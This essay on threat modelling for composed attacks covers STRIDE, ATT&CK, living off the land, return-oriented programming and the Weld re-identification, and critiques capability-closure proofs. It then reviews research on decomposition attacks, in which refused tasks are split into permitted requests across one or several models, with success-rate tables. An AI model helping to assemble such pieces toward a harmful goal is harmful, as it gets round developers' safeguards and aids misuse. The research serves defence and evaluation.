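# Threat modeling for attacks assembled from ordinary, individually harmless capabilities

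## Threat models and attacks made from ordinary tools

A composed attack combines permitted or ordinary actions that cause harm only together. For example, a clerk who is allowed to read files and send messages can leak the company payroll by reading it and sending it to someone outside the company. Security engineers have dealt with such attacks for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence now face them too, because an attack can combine models or requests that may each seem harmless when tested separately.

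Whether a system is safe against such attacks depends on who is attacking. A lock that stops a passer-by won't stop a cleaner with a key. Security teams therefore start with a threat model, an explicit description of who might attack, what they want, what they can use and what the defender can see.

### How security teams build a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the job was good enough. Working out what can go wrong is the hard part, and for a long time it depended on which experts were in the room. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, an internal Microsoft paper, gave product teams a list to work through. Its initials spell STRIDE:

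- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or doing something and being able to deny it
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls the paper revolutionary because it was the first to structure the search for threats. Outsiders could not read it until more than a decade after it was written.

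*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes how to apply the list. A team first draws a diagram of the system's running programs, its data stores, the people and outside services at its edges, and the data flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data crosses between trusted and untrusted parties. The team then checks each element against the list. All six threats apply to a running program, while a data store is open mainly to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. In the paper's worked example, an invented company collects accounting files from its sales staff, and the exercise reveals concerns the customer never mentioned, such as a salesperson overwriting a file to hide a suspicious sale.

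This method examines one component at a time, which Hernan and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. A team that has dealt with every threat to every component can argue that the system is secure but cannot prove it, since "frequently threats materialize only when systems are joined to create larger systems". They explain that joining systems tends to violate an assumption that one of them relied on. For example, a program written for a closed office network faces new threats on the internet. Kohnfelder and Garg had already described attacks in which one minor break-in leads to another, and they recommended finding the weakest link and strengthening it. This works if one link is weak, but if every link is a feature working as its makers intended, a team can check them all and find nothing to repair.

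STRIDE helps a team imagine possible attacks. To learn what intruders have done, the team can consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises on MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known intruders, another tried to detect them, and both needed a common vocabulary. The catalogue lists tactics, which are an intruder's short-term goals, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for enterprise systems. It also adds AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

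*Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid to sort threats by whether they could happen to the system and whether anyone has carried them out. Threats that meet both conditions get high priority. A threat that could happen but that no one has carried out gets medium priority, with the advice to consider its impact carefully. A new combination of familiar tools therefore starts at medium priority, no matter how often intruders have used each tool separately.

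A defender also cannot raise an alarm every time something in the catalogue occurs. Strom and colleagues give the example of checking a computer's network settings, which intruders do to find out where they are and technicians do to fix a connection. They say that an alert for every check would be excessive, and that the same is true of logins with a valid account.

### Living off the land

Some intruders "live off the land", carrying out whole operations with the administration tools already on a system instead of their own, so there is no malicious file to find. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), and its partners warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using this method to evade detection by blending in with routine Windows and network activity. A later joint guide from CISA (2024), the NSA, the FBI and agencies in four other countries reported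 that investigators had seen both Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups use it to get into critical infrastructure and stay there.

The guide mostly explains why defenders miss this kind of intrusion. Security teams tend to hunt for indicators of compromise, meaning file names, digital fingerprints or server addresses known from earlier attacks, and these intrusions leave few. The tools have valid signatures, and vendors of detection software may assume that they are safe. Administrators ask for exceptions so that nothing blocks their work. Vulnerability scanners and other automatic services also routinely perform highly privileged, odd-looking actions, which produce more log entries than analysts can handle.

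CISA also has evidence from its red teams. A red team is a group of people, or a system, that attacks a product on the defender's behalf to find its weaknesses. CISA's teams often use these methods on government networks, and the defenders rarely detect them. CISA bases "rarely" on experience, not a measured rate. Many of the organisations also had no record of normal activity, which makes the attacker's job easier. Still, the guide describes the problem as hard even for organisations that follow best practice.

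Administration tools are dual use because the same functions serve legitimate and harmful purposes. CISA calls it a "common misconception" that a program is safe to allow everywhere because it is a legitimate administrative tool. It advises keeping the set of such tools small, restricting who may run them, and recording a baseline of normal behaviour that includes the order in which people use programs. For example, if a familiar series of applications usually starts when someone logs on, an unfamiliar series at another hour may be worth investigating. CISA and its partner agencies say that no foolproof solution exists.

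Later work at MITRE addresses the same difficulty. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call techniques ambiguous when their observable traces do not reveal intent. They write that several such techniques may look benign individually but begin to form a pattern when they converge on a single system or user. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) set out to rate sources of log data for one technique at a time. They found that this "did not reflect how attackers actually operate" and switched to groups of techniques that share an objective. ATT&CK has also separated concealment from sabotage by splitting its old "Defense Evasion" tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Living off the land relies mostly on stealth, since it avoids triggering alarms rather than disabling them.

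### Return-oriented programming

Something similar can happen inside a single program. An attacker who exploits a memory flaw has to divert the program from its normal course and then give it something harmful to run. Attackers used to inject their own code. Defenders responded with W⊕X, a rule that a program may write to a region of memory or execute its contents, but not both, so injected code will not run. Intel and AMD built support for the rule into their processors, and Microsoft adopted it in Windows.

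Attackers could still use the code already in the program, and had been calling existing library functions since at least 1997. Defenders knew this but deployed W⊕X anyway. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, gives two reasons. A string of function calls runs straight through, without the branching that general computation needs, and a library's maintainers could remove the functions that attackers found most useful.

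Shacham showed that neither reason held. The new attack used fragments two or three instructions long instead of whole functions. Each fragment ends in a "return" instruction, which lets the attacker pass control to the next. Chained together, the fragments can move data, do arithmetic and branch, which is enough for any computation. Removing functions does not help, because the attack calls none. Some of the fragments are also unintended. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length and run together without gaps, so a different starting point yields different instructions, much as "dress" sits inside "address".

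*Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, shows that the technique also works on SPARC, a very different processor design whose fixed-length instructions leave no room for accidental readings. They challenge the "flawed, but pervasive, assumption" that keeping malicious code out also keeps malicious computation out. On most computers, they note, an attacker could already use a few library calls to load and run new code despite W⊕X, so the full power of the technique mattered in practice only where nobody could change the memory protections, as on one voting machine and the iPhone. They recommend defending against it with control-flow integrity, which holds a program to the paths its programmers laid down. Unlike W⊕X, which was concerned with where code came from, control-flow integrity checks the order in which it runs.

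Both of these older attacks begin with a forbidden step. Return-oriented programming needs a flaw to exploit, and an intruder who lives off the land must first get in, perhaps with a stolen password or through an exposed server. A defender who blocks that first step stops the rest of the attack.

### Threat models for AI systems

An AI service may have no such step to block, because the attacker can be a customer with an ordinary account. The attacker can use various capabilities, which are things a model, tool or service can do, such as read a file, send a message or write code. Most of these are dual use. Developers rely on safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop misuse. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use classifiers, which are separate programs, often models themselves, that sort requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Monitors and account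 bans are also safeguards.

Attackers can do more than converse with a model. An agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over several steps, and its scaffold is the code and tools around the model that let it plan, act and keep track of its work. Attackers can build their own scaffolds. They can also use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Banning an attacker's account does not stop them from using a private copy, and further training can remove any tendency the model had to refuse harmful requests.

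*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) defines a threat model for an attacker with access to several models. The attacker has a set of models *M* and wants an output *o* that satisfies some malicious condition, *r*(*o*) = 1. In each round, the attacker uses the record of earlier rounds to choose a model from *M* and a prompt for it, then receives the output. The attacker succeeds if an output meets the condition and fails after *N* unsuccessful rounds. When *M* contains only one model, this reduces to the usual question of whether that model alone can be misused. The attacker benefits from a larger set when the models have different strengths.

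Jones and colleagues add that the attacker must be limited in some way. Someone who could produce the malicious output unaided would succeed with any model, so their success would be uninformative. Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better an attacker does with a given model or tool than with what they already had. The threat model doesn't specify what the defender can see, and the defender in it doesn't compare requests or close accounts. Results under it therefore bear on how much refusal can prevent, but not on what monitoring might add.

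### Jailbreaks and composed attacks

A common way to misuse a leading model is to jailbreak it, which Jones and colleagues define as circumventing its refusal mechanism to produce malicious outputs. The attacker they study instead asks the well-guarded model only for things it may properly provide. They write that "even a perfectly aligned frontier model can enable harms" in this way, without producing a malicious output. A decomposition attack splits a task that a model would refuse into requests that it grants. Composed attacks are the wider class and can involve tools, files and accounts as well as models.

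Jailbreaks and composed attacks call for different repairs. In a jailbreak, the model gives a response it should not have given, and the developer can train the model against the trick or adjust a classifier to catch it. After a composed attack, an investigator may read every exchange and find no answer to correct. The attack as a whole may well violate the law or the terms of service even if no single step does. Training the model to refuse the individual steps would mean refusing programmers and office workers who ask for the same things every day, much as a network's owners cannot ban the tools their own administrators need. A developer who treats every case as a jailbreak will therefore keep strengthening refusals where they had not failed. Attackers can also combine the two methods, as those behind the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 did.

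## Why parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together

A composed attack can succeed even though every part of it has passed inspection, because showing that each part is safe does not prove that the combination is safe. This has little to do with AI. Data protection specialists encountered the problem in the 1990s, when a student identified a state governor's medical record by joining two lawfully available datasets.

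### The governor's hospital record

In May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. The state's Group Insurance Commission released hospital data on state employees to researchers after deleting the names, and Weld assured the public that this protected the patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, knew that Weld lived in Cambridge. She paid twenty dollars for the city's voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, birth date, sex and ZIP code. The hospital data also included birth date, sex and ZIP code. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes and then disputes the usual account, in which six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent Weld's record, including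 diagnoses and prescriptions, to his office.

The hospital data listed illnesses without names, but it could be linked to the named voter list through sex, ZIP code and date of birth. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) shows by counting why this worked so well. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 possible combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 registered voters, so many voters had a combination that no one else shared. Looking at one column at a time does not reveal this. In the paper's example table of twelve patients, six are Black and six are white, and seven are men and five are women. Neither race nor sex alone identifies anyone, but together they identify the only white woman.

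Sweeney estimated from 1990 census summaries that ZIP code, sex and full birth date probably made 87% of the US population unique, or 216 million people out of 248 million. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the estimate and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, though he suspected that the 1990 tables contributed to it because they give ages by ZIP code only in coarse bands. Golle's method assumes that births fall evenly over the year. If *n* people share a ZIP code, sex and birth year, the chance that no one else in the group shares a given person's birthday is then (364/365)^(*n*−1).

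Barth-Jones applies the same reasoning to Weld and argues that the famous match was less certain than people suppose. The voter list covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code without appearing on it. With 150 to 175 men of Weld's age in the ZIP code, Barth-Jones puts the chance that the match was right at 62% to 66%. That looks too low, because the calculation counts all of these men as possible alternatives to Weld, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. If 35% were unregistered, which is his figure for all Cambridge adults, about 60 possible alternatives remain and the chance rises to roughly 85%.

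Barth-Jones's other, stronger objection is that the voter list was superfluous. Newspapers had reported which hospital admitted Weld and on which day, what tests he had, and that he was diagnosed with influenza, so anyone with the hospital data could have confirmed his record from those reports. This makes Weld's case a poor guide to the risk for an ordinary patient. The problem of combination remains, because the news reports were also public and could be joined to the hospital data.

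Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test on ordinary people. Sweeney's team looked at volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames as matches.

The US government's fix made the fields linking hospital data to voter lists less precise, while leaving the lists on sale and the hospital data available to researchers. Under one standard in the federal health privacy rule that took effect in 2003, a released record may include the year of birth but not the exact date, and usually only the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that this would have hidden Weld among about 7,300 men. In a 2011 federal test on about 15,000 records prepared to this standard, a team of experts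 correctly identified two people.

### Capability closure

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the same logic in a general form for AI systems built from many tools and agents. The paper represents capabilities as points in a directed hypergraph. Each rule connects a set of input capabilities *S* to a set of output capabilities *T*. The rule applies only when every capability in *S* is present, and it then makes everything in *T* available. An ordinary graph, in which each arrow connects one point to another, would need extra points to show that two capabilities are both required.

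The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reachable from *A* by applying every rule whose inputs are present, adding the outputs, and repeating until nothing new appears. Spera's example is a travel assistant that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities, reading the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile.

| Round | Inputs now available | Capabilities added | Total |
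|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | read the request; look up the profile | 2 |
| 1 | request | search flights; search hotels; check visa rules | 5 |
| 2 | profile, flight search and hotel search | find the best price | 6 |
| 3 | best price and visa check; best price alone | book the flight; book the hotel | 8 |
| 4 | both bookings; flight booking; hotel booking | issue the itinerary; quote insurance; recommend activities | 11 |
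| 5 | both bookings and insurance | offer a discounted package | 12 |

An assistant that can only read the request reaches four capabilities: reading it, the two searches and the visa check. An assistant that can only look up the profile reaches only that one, because every rule that uses the profile also needs the searches. The two starting capabilities reach five capabilities separately and twelve together, so seven exist only because of the combination.

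### A three-line proof

Let *F* be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing from *F*. Joining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one, so a developer cannot ensure safety by approving tools one by one. For example, suppose a system has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where only *f* is forbidden. If the system's only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together give *f*, then {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are both safe, but their union is not.

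1. cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, because the rule lacks *u*₂, so {*u*₁} is safe.
2. cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, because the rule lacks *u*₁, so {*u*₂} is safe.
3. cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which contains *f*, so the union is unsafe.

In the Cambridge case, *u*₁ is the hospital data, *u*₂ is the voter list and *f* is a diagnosis with a name attached. Testing either part more carefully would not have helped, because neither had anything wrong with it.

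The proof depends on a rule with more than one input. If every rule had exactly one input, each reachable capability would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting point, and the set containing that starting point would already have been unsafe. Testing parts one at a time is therefore sound in such a system.

Few real systems are like that. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public collections of multi-tool tasks, and found at least one joint dependency in 42.6% of the runs (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). An automatic rule identified most of the dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have counted too many or too few. Checks against two other collections were still pending. These figures measure how often tools depend on each other jointly, as when the travel assistant needs both a profile and a flight search to find a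 price, not how often tools combine into something harmful.

Spera says the theorem is, to the author's knowledge, the first formal proof of the point for AI capabilities, but concedes that the underlying fact "is not a new mathematical observation". Logicians studying if-then rules knew it in the 1970s, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. A second paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a long-established database query language based on if-then rules. This is useful mainly because database researchers already have methods for updating such results when a rule changes. Spera works at a company called Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent filing on the method, and so has a commercial interest in its adoption.

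### Minimal unsafe sets

Adding capabilities to an unsafe set cannot make it safe, because a closure only grows as its starting set grows. For the same reason, every subset of a safe set is safe. The boundary between safe and unsafe therefore consists of minimal unsafe sets, which reach a forbidden outcome but would not if any one member were removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of these sets.

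The travel example shows how varied they can be. Suppose the customer's employer wants a person to approve every flight, so that booking a flight is forbidden to the assistant. There are five minimal unsafe sets:

- booking a flight, on its own
- finding the best price and checking visa rules
- finding the best price and reading the request
- reading the request and looking up the profile
- looking up the profile, searching flights, searching hotels and checking visa rules

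The fifth set has four capabilities, and any three of them are harmless together. A tester who tried every capability alone and then every pair would find the first four sets but miss the fifth.

### Increasing returns

The gain from adding a capability *v* to a set *A* is the number of capabilities it newly makes available, |cl(*A* ∪ {*v*})| − |cl(*A*)|. Spera also claims that this gain is submodular, meaning that a capability never adds more to a large collection than it would have added to a smaller part of it. This would matter to anyone searching for dangerous combinations, because when a quantity is submodular, a search that always takes the most productive next item reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best total possible for that number of items.

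The claim fails on Spera's own three-capability example. Adding *u*₂ to an empty set gains one capability, *u*₂ itself, but adding it after *u*₁ gains two, *u*₂ and *f*. The gap is larger in the Paris example, where the profile adds one capability on its own and eight once the assistant can read the request. The published proof relies on a theorem about rank, which counts the independent elements in a set, but the gain depends on the size of the closure, which counts everything reachable. Rank and closure size behave differently as soon as a rule has two inputs.

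The claim does hold if every rule has a single input. A set then reaches whatever its members reach separately, and any overlap can only reduce what a new member adds. But in these systems two safe sets never combine into an unsafe one, so the guarantee for step-by-step search applies where there are no dangerous combinations to find.

A search that picks the most promising capability at each step can do badly. Suppose a searcher may choose two capabilities. Two of the options each unlock one further capability on their own, while another two unlock nothing alone but ten capabilities together. At each step, the searcher compares a gain of two (the capability itself and the one it unlocks) with a gain of one, so they choose the first kind both times and finish with four capabilities. The other pair would have given twelve, but the searcher missed it because each half adds so little alone.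 A red team that builds attacks this way has no guarantee of noticing a dangerous pair.

Spera's proposed audit has a related gap. It uses a "near-miss frontier", a list drawn from rules that lack exactly one input, and its completeness proof relies on a lemma that every safe addition to a system starts from that list. In the three-capability example, an agent that begins with nothing could safely acquire *u*₁, but the frontier is empty because the only rule lacks both of its inputs. The lemma is therefore false, and the completeness proof fails.

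A defender who controls what gets added is in a better position than a searcher. Computing a closure is fast, taking time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list, so the defender can recompute it for the whole system whenever someone proposes a new tool. The defender would approve *u*₁ and then reject *u*₂, provided the rule joining them was on the list.

### Testing one set and listing them all

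Another of the paper's theorems is that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast solution. This is also wrong under the paper's definitions. A set can be tested by computing its closure to confirm that it contains something forbidden, then removing each member in turn and recomputing to confirm that the forbidden outcome disappears every time. Removing two or more members at once needs no separate test, because whatever remains is part of a set already found safe. A set of ten capabilities therefore takes eleven quick computations. If the problem were coNP-complete, this routine would prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

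The mistake seems to come from an earlier result about a different task. Spera's proof starts from the problem of recognising a minimal transversal, which it treats as coNP-complete. A transversal is a selection that includes at least one member of every group in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some group unrepresented. Recognising a minimal transversal is easy by the same method of removing members in turn. Finding all of them is a different task, and the Datalog paper, which repeats the claim about single sets, also cites the earlier work as a result on listing them all.

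A complete list of minimal unsafe sets can be enormous. If a forbidden outcome requires twenty ingredients, and each ingredient has its own three interchangeable tools that can supply it, those sixty tools form about 3.5 billion minimal unsafe sets. An evaluator can quickly check a combination they suspect, but finding every dangerous combination is a much larger job, which the section on red-team search discusses further.

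### Secure machines that leak when connected

Computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion about secrecy in the 1980s, while designing machines for users with different security clearances. One of their standards was noninterference, which requires that nothing done by users with access to secrets changes what other users see. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two machines that each meet this standard can create a system that violates it.

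Whether safe parts remain safe together depends partly on how they are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved as long as there is no feedback, meaning that no machine's output returns to it through the others. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, similarly found that a family of secrecy properties generally held when systems ran side by side or when one passed its output to the next, but often failed when information flowed in a loop. An agent that calls a tool, reads the result and calls it again works in such a loop, although the theorems concern formally specified machines, and nobody can specify a language model that precisely.

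Designers can address this problem by restricting how the parts connect or by holding each part to a stricter standard that still holds when parts are combined. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) offered one such standard, called restrictiveness. Practical tools have not always used such standards. Several program-checking tools enforce a condition that allows a secret to affect whether a program keeps running but otherwise forbids it to influence public output. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) showed that two programs can each satisfy this condition and yet be insecure when they run in parallel under fair scheduling. A stricter condition, which also forbids leaks through whether the program keeps running, still holds when programs are combined.

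Composition can improve security as well as weaken it. Mantel (2002) points out in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that a system can satisfy most secrecy properties just because its secret and public components are not connected, even if nobody has proved anything about the components.

This research also shows that Spera's capability model does not cover every kind of safety. In that model, taking something away from a safe system always leaves it safe, but McLean gives a counterexample for secrecy. A machine that may produce any output, whatever anyone types in, reveals nothing, because every output is consistent with every secret. If the machine is then restricted so that it repeats each secret input to the public users, it leaks every secret, even though it does nothing it could not have done before.

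### What the capability model leaves out

The model can find a dangerous combination only if someone has written down the rules and the forbidden outcomes. The Group Insurance Commission knew that its data held birth dates and ZIP codes, but a closure computed from its own files would have indicated that the data was safe, because the voter list was in another office and no rule mentioned it. Listing every rule is even harder for AI systems, since a general-purpose model can connect tools in ways that their makers never wrote down. A clean result therefore means only that the listed rules don't lead to a listed harm.

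The model cannot represent a safeguard as an added capability, such as a monitor that watches the other tools, because adding a capability never makes an unsafe set safe. An analyst can represent a safeguard only by deleting the rules it blocks, which assumes that it blocks them every time. The model also treats capabilities as permanent once acquired, so it leaves out limits such as an attacker's budget, an account that the provider closes partway through the attack, or a stolen password that expires.

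The model also treats each capability as either present or absent, and assumes that a rule always works when its inputs are there. Even the voter list didn't fit this, since on its own it gave only a probable match for Weld. AI skills vary far more. An AI model may write working code for a given task once in twenty attempts. If an evaluator marks that skill as absent, no rule that requires it can apply, while marking it as present may fill the analysis with attacks that would almost never work. Spera lists rules that fire only with some probability as an open problem, and notes that the calculation becomes harder when several of them depend on the same earlier step.

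## Completing a refused task from permitted requests

Someone who wants help that a language model refuses to give can ask for pieces of the task and assemble the replies, much as finding Governor Weld's diagnosis required combining two sources. The pieces can sit inside a single prompt, in separate requests to one model, or in requests to several models. Where the assembly happens matters to the defender because it determines whether the developer's systems ever handle anything harmful.

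### Splitting inside a single prompt

In a compositional jailbreak, the attacker splits a forbidden request into pieces within one prompt and leaves the model to reassemble it. A filter that looks for harmful wording in the prompt may find none. However, the model still has to write the harmful answer, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter on the model's output could block it. The paper says the same of jailbreaks that begin with an innocent conversation and escalate step by step, since these also have to end in a reply the model should not have given. Both therefore call for the same repairs as any other jailbreak.

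### What an attacker can infer from all the answers

When an attacker asks separate questions and assembles the answers elsewhere, no single reply has to contain anything harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call this attacker an inferential adversary, someone who wants to learn something and doesn't care whether the model states it. A security adversary wants to make the model give a particular forbidden reply, so an evaluator can score the attack by marking each reply acceptable or unacceptable. An inferential adversary would score zero by this method even if they had learned everything they wanted.

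Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring safety by what the attacker believes before the first question and after the last answer. Suppose a forbidden question has one correct answer. The attacker gives that answer probability *p* at the start, and probability *q* after reading all the replies. The leakage is then

*q* × log(*q*/*p*)

An attacker who already knew the answer learns nothing, so *q* equals *p* and the leakage is zero. Multiplying by *q* stops the measure from exaggerating tiny changes. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% both make an attacker nine times more confident, but the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, where the attacker still almost certainly doesn't know the answer.

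The experiments tested this on biology and chemistry questions from a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, with small open-weight models as the attackers. Splitting the questions leaked more information on average than an automated jailbreak did and set off the safety filter less often.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) object to the test that Glukhov and colleagues used. They found that two of Anthropic's Claude models answered more than 99.9% of its questions when asked directly, so an attacker would have had no reason to split the questions up. Glukhov and colleagues had partly allowed for this by keeping only questions that a separate safety filter flagged, and by placing that filter in front of the model. Their experiment therefore shows that splitting can get past a filter, but it is weaker evidence that splitting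 extracts anything a leading developer was withholding.

If safety means limiting what an attacker can infer, the developer has to limit the total leaked across all questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, a developer who wants to cap the total over 100 questions must hold each answer to a hundredth of the cap. Their illustrative defence does this by replacing answers with blanks at random. If an answer could leak 2 units and the limit per answer is 0.02, users get a real answer once in a hundred tries. Honest users lose as many answers as attackers do, because the defence does not distinguish between them. Glukhov and colleagues also prove more generally that any defence that meets such a limit restricts what honest users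 can learn when their questions overlap with the forbidden ones.

The idea comes from privacy research, which moved from deleting names to differential privacy, a method that adds controlled noise to answers so that no one person's data affects them much. Noise suits statistics better than conversation, because a health researcher can still use a slightly inaccurate average, while a programmer can do nothing with a blank reply. The guarantee also requires the developer to specify the forbidden questions and what attackers might already know, which hardly seems possible for a general-purpose model. The leakage measure is more practical for evaluators, who can choose the questions and the attacker.

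### Larger models and partial refusals

A model that gives better answers to harmless questions may also give an attacker better material. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested this with 600 harmful aims. The same model, with its refusals removed, always wrote the subquestions and combined the answers, while the model that answered them varied. Four AI judges compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that gave more practical help. Within two families of open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, the results built from larger models' answers often won.

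The answering models responded to about 90% of the subquestions without any refusal. DeepSeek's model flatly refused 11% of them and did comparatively badly in the pairings, which Liao and colleagues attribute to flat refusals leaving little to combine. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flatly refused fewer than 2% but partly refused 19%, and its combined results remained competitive. Liao and colleagues conclude that a partial refusal can still supply useful fragments. That is plausible, and it should worry a developer who counts every partial refusal as a success. But GPT-5.2 is a strong model that answered 79% of the subquestions in full, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those answers from that of the partial ones.

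Liao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be riskier. They imagine a perfect imitator of the training data answering the same *k* questions, and ask how often its combined answers would be harmful. The real model's rate differs from the imitator's by at most √(*k*Δ/2), where Δ is how much worse the real model predicts the imitator's answers than the imitator itself does. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so the bound ties their risk more closely to what was latent in the data. As Liao and colleagues say, this does not prove that risk must rise with size. The bound is also loose. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so with five questions the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.4 for a whole answer, and small errors on each word soon add up to more than that.

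The case therefore rests mainly on the experiment, which also has gaps. The models in a family can differ in training as well as size. The judges ranked the answering models against each other, so the rankings do not show how much any of them added to what the combining model could have written alone.

### Hard parts for one model, harmful parts for another

Jones and colleagues included the use of several models in their threat model, and were the first to show that an attacker can do more with several models than with one. Many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones. A strong, well-guarded model will do the difficult parts, and a weak model that rarely refuses requests can do the harmful ones.

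In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether a weak and a strong model together could write code with deliberate security flaws, of the kind an attacker might try to slip into a shared software project. They paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws, for 300 examples. An attempt succeeded if the code did its job and contained the chosen flaw. They tried five open-weight models as the weak partner and three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 as the strong one. The largest gain came from pairing Meta's Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time, while the best result for either alone was 3.3%.

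Comparing the attack with each model on its own requires two baselines. In the single-shot baseline, one model gets the whole task at once. In the single-model decomposition baseline, the task is split the same way as in the attack, but one model does all the parts. Without the second baseline, an evaluator could not tell whether the gain came from using two models or from splitting the task, which often helps with harmless work too.

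Splitting the task cut Llama 2 70B's refusal rate from 46% to 3%, but its success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.3% because it still couldn't write the code. Claude 3 Opus had the ability Llama 2 70B lacked, but it refused every time under both baselines.

Jones and colleagues ran the same comparisons on other tasks, including hacking scripts, explicit images and social media posts meant to turn particular readers against a politician. The table gives percentage success rates for some of the pairs.

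| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak model, whole task | Weak model, task split | Strong model, whole task | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
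| Manipulative posts, one reader | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulative posts, two readers | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The gains vary a great deal, and an attacker needs a weak model that rarely refuses and is reasonably competent. Mixtral rarely refused and already wrote flawed code 25.3% of the time on its own, so adding Opus raised its rate only to 31.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. Paired with Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, Mixtral did slightly worse than it did alone. Llama 2 13B never got above 4% with any partner, mainly because it refused more than 80% of the time.

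The Mistral 7B row shows why the second baseline matters. The model gained almost 21 points just from having the task split, and Opus added fewer than four. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute the full 24-point gain to the combination.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

GPT-4 judged all the results except the images, and another AI model wrote the coding and hacking tasks. GPT-4 also simulated the readers of the political posts, using the posting histories of accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so that experiment provides little evidence about whether the posts would change a real person's mind.

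Jones and colleagues say that expert labelling of all 12,000 outputs in the flawed-code experiment would have cost too much, and that some of them struggled to judge the code without AI help. They argue that a weak judge should be equally wrong about single models and combinations, since the same weak model writes the final version in both cases. This may not hold, because the final version may keep some of the strong model's polish, and a judge could mistake polished code for working code.

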